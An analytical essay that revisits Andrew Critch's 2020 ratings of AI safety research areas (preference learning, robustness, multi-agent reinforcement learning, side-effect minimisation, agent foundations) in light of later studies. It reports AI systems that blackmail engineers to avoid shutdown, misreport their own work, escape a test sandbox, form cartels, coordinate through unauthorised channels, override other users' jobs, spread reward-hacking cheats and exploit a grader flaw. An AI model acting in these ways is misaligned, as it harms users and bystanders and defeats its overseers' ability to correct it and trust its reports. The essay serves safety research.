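The commenter Nisan raised the same issue. He would believe Critch if alignment were so easy that any product that passed a company's internal review and did not immediately lead to lawsuits would be aligned enough not to end the world. He did not think it was that easy, and he thought companies would have a reason to release systems with "slipshod alignment", which might then take actions that nobody wanted. On this view, a product can seem reliable to customers without being existentially safe, because they notice when it fails at ordinary tasks but can't easily notice a tendency that would appear only in rare and dangerous circumstances.

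Nisan also thought better alignment techniques could support public demands on AI companies, as Critch wanted research to do. Once the techniques exist, the public can reasonably demand that companies not sell systems that do things literally nobody wants. Some tools for group decisions may also need aligned systems as components. His example was an agent that helps two people draw up a mutually beneficial contract within limits set by a third person's policy. Building it requires knowing how to build an agent that does what one person wants, and slipshod alignment might not be good enough.

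Shah made the most detailed argument of this kind, and he made it on Critch's terms. He argued that most governance demands will require AI systems to have some property that people can name but not define exactly, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, engineers first have to work out which behaviour has the property and turn those judgements into a training signal that rewards that behaviour. Shah called this the specification problem, and the usual ways of tackling it include learning from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. Engineers then need robustness methods to make sure that the system has the property in all situations, including ones that did not come up in training. He expected this approach to work within a decade for some demands, for example that language systems should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

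Shah counted four of the six papers on Critch's preference-learning list as clear examples of work on the specification problem. If Shah is right, the two lowest-scoring areas provide the methods for meeting the demands that led Critch to score other areas highly. Critch gave fairness a 6 partly because research on it answers a governance demand, and it is hard to see why a general method for making systems obey such demands should get a 1. Critch could answer that companies will develop these methods anyway, but he gave interpretability an 8 despite the same consideration.

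Later work complicates the middle of Shah's procedure, because a training signal does not always determine what a system learns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other developers write model specifications, documents that describe how they want their systems to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed. Engineers who want a system to be fair may therefore need to teach it which principle its training examples are meant to illustrate.

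William_S asked whether Critch was also sceptical about learning what people would want after thinking about a question for longer and with help. *ARCHES* had included a research direction on AI-assisted deliberation, but few people were working on it in 2020. William_S thought that a system that captured these preferences could help to solve many of the other problems on Critch's list. But he saw reasons not to rely on that, since people might need decent solutions before AI could provide them, and would need some understanding of their own to check its answers. He also guessed that research on fairness and on combining many people's preferences would need preference learning as a component, though he was open to the view that commercial incentives would produce it in time.

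Critch's argument from incentives is weakest for preferences on reflection. An advertiser gains from knowing what will make someone click, and may lose from a system that knows the person would rather spend less time online. But Critch scored areas as they stood, and William_S said that learning preferences on reflection was not yet a research area. A score of 1 for the whole field is compatible with a much higher score for this part.

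### Human feedback from 2017 to ChatGPT

Critch predicted in 2020 that preference learning would take off, and that researchers would quickly adapt it if a new way of training machines overtook reinforcement learning. Both happened within two years. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in a text, and researchers soon added preference learning as a second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

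Safety-minded researchers did much of the early work. Christiano began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017, managed by Dario Amodei, who later headed Anthropic. An early trial on language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and some of its members began applying the results to OpenAI's products.

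In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Its engineers had trained GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to imitate answers written by people, and then trained it on people's rankings of its outputs. Human judges preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, after similar training. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than they could recall for any consumer internet application.

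These events bear out Critch's view that companies would use preference learning to sell products. He was less accurate about which products, as he had expected models of consumers for advertising and design, but the best-known result was an assistant that people used directly. Soon after ChatGPT came out, people disputed whether the research had brought powerful AI closer, and by how much.

Christiano defended his work in early 2023, arguing that researchers can't productively study the harder problems of alignment until they have tried basic solutions and seen how they fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. He did not think human feedback had mattered much commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and he thought others would have developed the method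 anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

A critic in the comments thought this far too low. In his view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and human feedback accounted for at least half of its impact. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks. The critic also doubted that others would have done the same work soon. About two and a half years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other laboratory with a comparable training method was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

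The closest thing to an experiment came in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened and insulted some users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback of this kind. If so, the critic said, the method determined whether a company could sell the product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not. The case is weak evidence at best, because it depends on a guess about Microsoft's training and because the chatbot also differed from ChatGPT in being able to search the web.

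All these estimates are guesses, but even the highest is a matter of months. Losing sixteen weeks would make little difference to a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate. Critch's argument about release dates works only if the effect is larger than this or the research's benefit is very close to zero. Christiano's defence also has a problem. If imitation works nearly as well as human feedback, then human feedback did not make the released products much safer either, and most of the research's value lies in whatever later work it made possible.

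### Alignment tests and release decisions

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is the kind of case Nisan feared. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude 4 models were the first on which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. One problem that surfaced was *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on its own does something seriously harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in one evaluation.

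Anthropic still released the Claude 4 models. The blackmail took place in fictional scenarios, and a customer using the model to write software would have had no reason to notice the problem. In Critch's terms, the product was reliable enough to sell, but alignment research could still improve it a lot.

Anthropic then did improve it, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation. The training methods its researchers used are relevant to robustness. In experiments on older models, they found that training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. Training on the reasons for good behaviour carried over better. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an article about the results, reports that training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training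 on the same responses with ethical deliberation included cut it to 3%. In another experiment, a small set of conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as about 28 times as much data resembling the test, even though the AI in those conversations faced no dilemma of its own.

These findings support Shah's claim that a training signal and robustness methods are needed together, since a model can learn to pass a test without learning what the test is meant to measure. They also fit Critch's prediction that companies would do this work themselves, although Anthropic did it only after an assessment revealed the problem. A perfect score on one evaluation does not rule out other problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging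 code and assisting fraud.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than the previous model on tests of alignment. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

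This looks like the first rule in the table. Greater ability did not make up for poor alignment, and with better alignment research the model would presumably have gone on sale in October. Yet Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, so it is weak evidence of how companies usually decide. The model also got worse on alignment while it improved at other things. In the worked example, reliability rises by a point every year whatever happens. If real systems can become less reliable, the industry may not reach a given standard without research aimed at it.

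By then OpenAI was applying alignment standards well before release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some of its training that August after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which developers test a system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, among other things. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier.

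Critch and Christiano had argued only about the release of AI systems. If a system can do harm while its developers are still training it, alignment research can reduce the danger before release, a benefit that Critch's argument leaves out. But under the new policy, his argument also applies to training. If a company will not train its next model until it has evidence of alignment, researchers who supply that evidence help the company train it sooner.

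### The neglect forecast

Critch gave preference learning a neglect score of 1 in 2020 and forecast 0 for 2030. He gave robustness a 3 and forecast 1. These forecasts have held up well as predictions of how much work companies would do. According to *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, human feedback had become steadily more central across the industry by October 2023, and companies that had been sceptical of it, such as Cohere, were trying hard to hire engineers who could implement it.

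A busy field can still be neglected in Critch's sense, and a 0 for preference learning would mean no shortfall in technical progress. In 2026 one leading developer withheld its newest model because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions, and researchers at another were still finding out why good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Human feedback also has limits that more engineers will not necessarily remove. It rewards whatever the people giving it approve of, and those people can be mistaken or misled, which becomes more likely as the systems become more capable than they are.

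Critch could reply that he meant progress relative to what existential safety needs, and that in his view it needs little from this area. But he also thought a machine that does good things for people will probably have to understand what is good for them. By that standard, preference learning was still some way from 0 at the end of 2026, with just over three years of the forecast left.

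## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and side-effect minimisation: 2 and 4 out of 10

Preference learning and robustness mostly help the people who buy a product. Multi-agent reinforcement learning concerns how AI systems deal with each other, and side-effect minimisation concerns how they affect everyone else. Buyers have less reason to care about these problems, but Critch thought they accounted for most of the existential risk. He still gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, because he feared what companies would do with better ways of training groups of machines. He gave side-effect minimisation 4 because he thought the subject was more useful but researchers were working on the easiest part of it.

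### Training several agents at once

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI systems learn from rewards by trial and error in the same environment, and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. This makes learning harder because the others' behaviour keeps changing. For example, a delivery robot that has learned to go first through a doorway will start to collide with a second robot once that robot learns to do the same.

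Critch sorts work in the field in three ways:

- **Task.** Agents may share one objective (cooperative), have objectives that partly conflict (competitive), or have opposed objectives, so that one's gain is another's loss (adversarial).
- **Training.** A central process may observe all the agents and control how they learn, or each agent may learn privately.
- **Communication.** Agents may have a channel for messages that do nothing except inform, or they may have only each other's ordinary actions to go by.

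Critch was most interested in agents that train separately, have competing objectives and can send each other messages, because AI systems from different institutions will probably interact under roughly those conditions. A company can give its own warehouse robots a shared objective and train them centrally, but it cannot do that with another company's robots.

He expected the field's main use to be fleets of machines. These depend on such research, since a company can't deploy many robots unless it can keep them from obstructing each other. People would also find it hard to keep up with such fleets. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* now expects some institutions to become agent-only where AI agents are faster or cheaper than people.

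### Cooperation and collusion

Critch was most hopeful about projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate even though their tasks put them in competition. Fleets that can resolve conflicts are less likely to fight, and so less likely to hurt people. But he thought even this work might help machines collude and leave humans out.

A small example shows why it is hard to have one without the other. Suppose two online shops let AI agents set their prices, and each agent's reward is its shop's daily profit. Each earns 2 a day if both charge a low price and 5 if both charge a high price. An agent that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 7 that day, and the rival earns nothing. An agent that looks only one day ahead will undercut. But if the rival responds by charging the low price from then on, the undercutter earns 9 over two days, 7 and then 2, when it would have earned 10 by keeping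 its price high. Two agents that learn this will both charge the high price, at their customers' expense.

The same numbers could apply to two drone fleets that can either share the airspace or fight over it and drop wreckage on the people below. In that case, the agents' ability to reciprocate protects the public. The agents have learned the same thing in both cases, and only the effect on outsiders differs.

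Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) name these outcomes in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, *conflict* is the same failure among agents with different goals, and *collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as between competitors in a market. Research that makes agents better at cooperating should reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it may well increase collusion.

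*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic had trained the models on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8.

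Critch's larger worry, beyond price-fixing, was that machines might cooperate with each other better and faster than they do with people. People could then gradually lose their influence, and perhaps their place in the economy, as they do in the production web.

The commenter Sammy Martin, who was working on learning algorithms for repeated votes, objected to how Critch drew the boundary between fields. *ARCHES* had described multi-agent research as exploratory work that would put the leading kind of AI system into social dilemmas every few years and classify its behaviour. Martin thought the hopeful projects in the 2020 essay went further, because they involved choosing a mechanism, such as a voting rule, that would make agents cooperate. He asked whether such projects already belonged to computational social choice and were therefore a higher priority, since Critch had scored that field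 7.

Martin is right about some of this work, and a researcher designing voting rules for AI agents should not be discouraged by the 2. But the score is for a typical contribution. If a tenth of the field's papers deserved a 7 and the rest about 1.4, the average would still be 2. Some of the promising work also involves no group decisions, such as a 2017 method on Critch's reading list in which each agent considers how its behaviour will change what the others learn. Another good reason to keep the scores separate is that social choice starts from people's preferences, whereas agents can learn to cooperate without any person's preferences counting.

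Less than a month after Critch's essay, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They named four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. In one of their examples of commitment, a car in heavy traffic may let another car in front of it, but only if the second car can commit to continuing across the lanes instead of staying there.

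Dafoe and colleagues shared Critch's worry. They warned that agents can use cooperative skill to exclude others, and that some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion. They concluded that researchers should study these dangers as part of the programme. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that cooperative AI systems should be better at acting together to restrain systems that seek power. That would be a large benefit, but only if the cooperative systems are on humanity's side, which skill at cooperation does not ensure.

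### Harm to the user and harm to others

Side-effect minimisation starts from the observation that a machine told to do one thing may damage others that nobody thought to mention. Critch divides the harm by who suffers it and how it comes about:

- An *accident* harms the person the system is working for, as when a cleaning robot breaks its owner's vase.
- A *unilateral externality* harms someone else through the system's own actions, as when the robot empties its dirty water into the neighbour's garden.
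- A *multilateral externality* harms someone else through the interaction of several parties. Two companies' delivery robots might each stop on the same stretch of pavement and together leave no room for a wheelchair, although either one alone would have.

He thought each kind was harder to avoid than the one before it. He gave the area no more than 4 because most of the research in 2020 was about accidents. He accepted that accidents were a sensible place to start, but he expected multilateral externalities to become urgent very soon after companies had dealt with unilateral ones well enough to sell their products legally, because courts find it much easier to punish harm when someone is clearly responsible for it.

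Critch thought this had causes beyond the law. Two agents with different aims make each other's surroundings more complicated, so each has to put more effort into predicting the other and has less left for considering people outside the deal.

### Attainable utility preservation

Critch's reading list includes *attainable utility preservation*, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed in *Conservative Agency* for cases where nobody can list all the side effects in advance. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent can avoid a lot of damage by preserving its ability to achieve many other goals, even randomly chosen ones.

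The designer gives the agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary function i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could still earn on that function after taking action a in situation s. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then learns from a reduced reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

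Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the fraction measures change relative to what the agent could achieve by doing nothing. The designer chooses λ, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and the robot could earn 10 on each by doing nothing, so the scale is 20. Driving straight through a vase earns a main reward of 1 but cuts one of the auxiliary values from 10 to 2, so the penalty is 8/20, or 0.4. Going round the vase earns 0.9 and cuts the same value from 10 to 9, a penalty of 0.05. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the direct route scores about 0.73 and the detour about 0.87, so the robot goes round.

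Turner and colleagues have the agent compare acting with doing nothing afresh at each step, which avoids two problems. If the agent compared the world with its starting state, it would be penalised when a clock's hands moved. If it compared the world with one in which it had never acted at all, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from the rubbish might save it, collect the reward and then throw it away. Turner and colleagues also penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. An earlier method called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, is a special case of theirs.

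The tests used five small grid worlds with hazards such as a crate that the agent could push irretrievably into a corner. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough for the method to work. But the simplest version of the agent still disabled its off-switch, because most of the effect appeared a step after the action. One remedy is for the agent to compare what would follow from each choice over more steps.

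### A thousand emitters within the law

This kind of penalty does not help much with multilateral externalities. For example, 1,000 AI-run factories might share a river that can safely absorb 500 units of a pollutant. The law allows each factory to release 5 units and each releases only 1, but together they release 1,000, twice what is safe. The limit would have been adequate for 100 factories, and perhaps there were 100 when the legislature passed it.

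No court will find a culprit, and each factory can also show that it made no difference, because the total would have been 999 without it.

An agent using attainable utility preservation makes the same calculation. It compares releasing its unit with not releasing it, while the other 999 agents release theirs. If the fish die whenever the total passes 500, they die either way. Goals that involve living fish are equally unachievable in both cases, so the penalty is zero.

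If the damage rises gradually with the total, the penalty is above zero but tiny. A designer could raise λ until the penalty mattered, but the agent would then refuse many harmless actions with equally small effects. The right penalty also depends on facts that the agent can't learn from its own effects, such as the number of factories. If only 100 factories released 1 unit each, the total would be a fifth of what the river can take, and no factory would need a penalty. In the original example, the river becomes safe if every factory cuts its release to half a unit, or if 500 factories stop, and either plan requires the factories to agree on who does what. This is why Critch saw so much value in work that would help AI systems and their designers reach common knowledge of how to avoid externalities.

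Researchers have made a start on the technical part. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider warehouse robots that do no harm individually but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. Their method works as follows:

1. Each robot plans its own task.
2. A central monitor estimates the harm from all the plans together and turns it into a joint penalty.
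3. The monitor divides the penalty among the robots, charging more to those that could have done more to reduce the harm.
4. The robots plan again with their shares of the penalty in mind.

Under their formula, 1,000 identical factories would each have to bear a thousandth of the joint penalty, so the harm would no longer go uncounted. But the method needs a monitor that knows about the harm and can make every agent take its share. A warehouse owner can provide one, whereas a river with 1,000 owners would need a regulator. The robots also put their own tasks first, so the method is best suited to harms they can avoid with little disruption to those tasks.

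### Experiments with teams of language models

By 2026 companies were using teams of language-model agents to write software, and researchers could test how such teams behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In Critch's notation, this compares single/single with single/multi.

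One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to treat at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients meant spending an average of at least $1,445 a patient.

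With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on the other task.

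On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's 24-point advantage fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task. Reviewing each other's code did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

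A team of agents with one owner can appoint a safety lead. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied the harder case in which every agent works for a different person. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where the users' requests compete for something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In each scenario, either one coordinator served all the users (multi/single), or each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages (multi/multi).

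| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software changes before a deadline (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent clinic appointments (% handled successfully) | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the remaining setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of them.

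When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Scoring agents on group welfare alone would therefore have rewarded them for overriding people they did not work for.

Paliskara and colleagues found remedies for each setting, and some teams then beat the coordinator. With stricter booking instructions, for example, Opus 5 teams in the clinic went from 71% to 95%. But the remedies differed from setting to setting, and letting only a lead agent place orders did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Outside a laboratory, agents that meet by chance may have no lead and no shared instructions.

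*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how bad behaviour spreads. The agents were given programming problems, each with one faulty test that they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

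Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record then cheated themselves. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

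These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. But a similar outbreak has occurred without a planted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. After the group had solved 37 of them, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through a shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

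### Evidence for the scores

The experiments give good but indirect support to the 6 for educational value, which Critch gave because the field shows how hard it is to make many agents behave well. In 2026, researchers learned things from teams that they could not have learned from single agents, including that the most capable model can have the largest safety gap on one task and the smallest on another. But the researchers grouped existing models and did not train them together, so the experiments show the value of studying groups of AI agents, which a student could do without contributing to multi-agent reinforcement learning.

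For the same reason, the experiments provide little evidence about whether better multi-agent training would be harmful. They are consistent with the low helpfulness score, since a company that learns how to fix its agent teams can deploy more of them. But the fixes also made the sepsis program catch more patients, and Critch's score hardly accounts for benefits of that kind.

The best evidence for the score of 2 comes from developers' own training. Besides the cartels, Anderson discusses an incident in which many OpenAI agents coordinated through channels that OpenAI had not meant them to use. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction had made them more likely to defer to other agents in general. If so, training for useful cooperation led to cooperation that nobody had authorised, which is close to what Critch predicted. But this is one developer's explanation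 of one incident, and outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

One of Vaid's results goes against Critch's wider view. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks its alignment training may partly explain this. If so, work on single systems can stop some failures from spreading through groups. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

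These experiments do not directly test side-effect minimisation. They do support Critch's ordering of the difficulties, because agents that behaved acceptably alone caused harm together. A score of 4 still seems reasonable for an area that mostly studies single agents, but methods for reducing joint harm, such as Rustagi and Saisubramanian's, would deserve a higher score.

### The neglect forecasts

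Critch forecast that the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning would fall from 4 in 2020 to 0 in 2030. He expected the field to keep growing because agents that train against each other give each other ever harder lessons, which makes them useful for training many kinds of AI systems. He doubted that the field would become more civic-minded unless arguments like his changed researchers' minds.

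Some researchers did take up the civic side. In May 2021 a Swiss non-profit committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which launched a $10 million funding call in June 2026 with partners including Google DeepMind. Even so, Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people had "systematically underappreciated and understudied" the risks of multi-agent systems. In August 2026 Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent tests in system cards, the test reports that developers publish with their models.

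The forecast of 0 for neglect in 2030 may turn out right for methods of training agents together, which developers have strong commercial reasons to improve. But it looks wrong for knowledge of how to keep groups of agents safe, which is what counts here because Critch defined neglect by what existential safety needs. Correcting the forecast would hardly change the ranking. If the correct figure were 4, helpfulness multiplied by neglect would be 8, half the 16 for side-effect minimisation.

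For side effects, Critch forecast a fall of one point, from 5 to 4, because he expected the law to keep paying too little attention to multilateral externalities. His forecast has held up well, and even the easier problems remain unsolved. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 language models that carried out 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model changed or sent something the user had not authorised, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which one the user meant. In about half of those runs, the effects reached someone outside the user's organisation. The rate ranged from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst, although all the models completed a similar share of the tasks.

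Users may not notice such damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent does what the user asked but also, say, deletes unrelated files. The term reflects the false reassurance that users get from seeing the task finished. Both benchmarks test for changes that an agent had no permission to make, whereas every factory in the river example had permission.

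## Agent foundations and human–robot interaction: areas valued for what they teach

Critch valued agent foundations, like multi-agent reinforcement learning, more for what it teaches researchers than for its results. He scored agent foundations 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, the highest educational score in his table. Human–robot interaction scored 6 for helpfulness and 7 for educational value. Even its helpfulness score depends on education, because Critch hoped the field would change how AI researchers in general think about people.

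### What agent foundations researchers study

Textbook theories of rational choice usually assume an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, thinks without using time or energy, and stands outside the world it is reasoning about. No such agent can exist, so researchers in agent foundations look for theories that work without these assumptions.

*Logical induction*, which Critch, Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues published in 2016, is a theory of reasoners who have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π should give it a 10% chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π and so has a probability of either 0 or 1. Garrabrant and his colleagues used the rules of a market instead:

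1. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true.
2. Any reasonably fast computer program may buy and sell shares at those prices.
3. No program may be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

If the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, a program can sell a share in each claim. It takes 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 20 cents a share on average. Under the third rule, this can't go on for ever, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can obey all three rules, although theirs is far too slow to use.

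Other researchers study *embedded agency*, the problems of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Unlike a chess program, a robot that can reach its own power cable must take its own workings into account when it chooses an action. In a 2024 paper, Abram Demski, who wrote the best-known introduction to the subject with Garrabrant, treated self-modification as a separate class of action with known and certain effects. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes how he dropped that assumption in 2025 and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

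Critch scored the area so highly for education because of this habit of finding and removing assumptions. He regarded agents and their decisions as the building blocks of society, and thought no other area did as well at questioning the assumptions behind existing approaches to existential safety. For example, if a safety law required an inspector to approve an AI system before anyone used it, a student of embedded agency would ask how useful the approval is if the system can later rewrite itself.

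The same abstraction can also mislead students. A theorem about reasoners with far more computing power than any real machine may barely apply to people or language models, and it is hard to test. Students could end up replacing their old assumptions with new ones.

### Misuse and secrecy

Critch gave agent foundations a helpfulness score of only 3, mainly because people can use a better theory of agency for almost anything. Advertisers who understood human decisions extremely well could control public opinion to an unreasonable degree, and he thought this had arguably already happened with the crude models of 2020. Somebody might also build an extremely capable decision-making system whose goals were incompatible with human existence. He advised researchers to apply what they learned to interpretability, fairness, computational social choice and accountability, and was much less sure about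 using it to speed up machine learning in general.

Critch did not advise agent foundations researchers to keep their results secret. He argued that fundamental theory is hard to communicate even on purpose, so nobody is likely to leak it by accident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he used to work, had been more cautious. A MIRI employee commenting on its 2025 fundraiser said that it had made its research "closed-by-default" years earlier, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence.

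Critch sees little need for secrecy, which weakens his argument about misuse. If other theorists struggle to absorb these results, advertisers will too, and the harm should come slowly. The benefits would come slowly for the same reason, so a low score may still be right, but more because the research has little influence than because it is dangerous.

### A million operations

Critch used a calculation to explain why society needs to understand agents so well. He asked readers to imagine any of these events happening at least a million times, which he called a modest number given the world's population:

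- A person delegates a task to an AI system and so gives up some control over the world.
- An AI system makes and acts on a decision that might matter a lot to society.
- A company starts using an AI system in a new setting, where it might have important side effects.
- An AI system builds or upgrades another one, or itself, and puts it to use.
- Two AI systems interact, perhaps at the expense of outsiders.
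- An hour passes in which AI technology has more control over the state of the Earth than people do.

Now suppose that none of these operations must ever cause some outcome, such as human extinction. If each is safe with probability p, all of them are safe with probability p^1,000,000. To be just 55% confident that nothing goes wrong, people need

p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

or about 99.99994%. The table shows how quickly the overall chance changes with the risk of a single operation.

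| Chance that one operation causes the outcome | Chance that a million operations are all safe |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 1.67 million | 55% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Critch made a similar calculation for harm that accumulates, such as pollution or the exhaustion of a resource. If society can bear 100 units of damage, he wrote, each operation may cause at most 0.00001 units on average. The limit should be 0.0001 (100 divided by a million), but the error doesn't affect his argument.

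The calculation shows that a risk nobody would notice in one product can be intolerable across a society. It also shows how little ordinary testing can establish. If an operation succeeds 1,000 times in a row under constant conditions, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. Critch's standard is about 5,000 times stricter, so testing for it would take about five million trials without a failure. Even those trials would not show that the standard is met in real use, because real conditions change.

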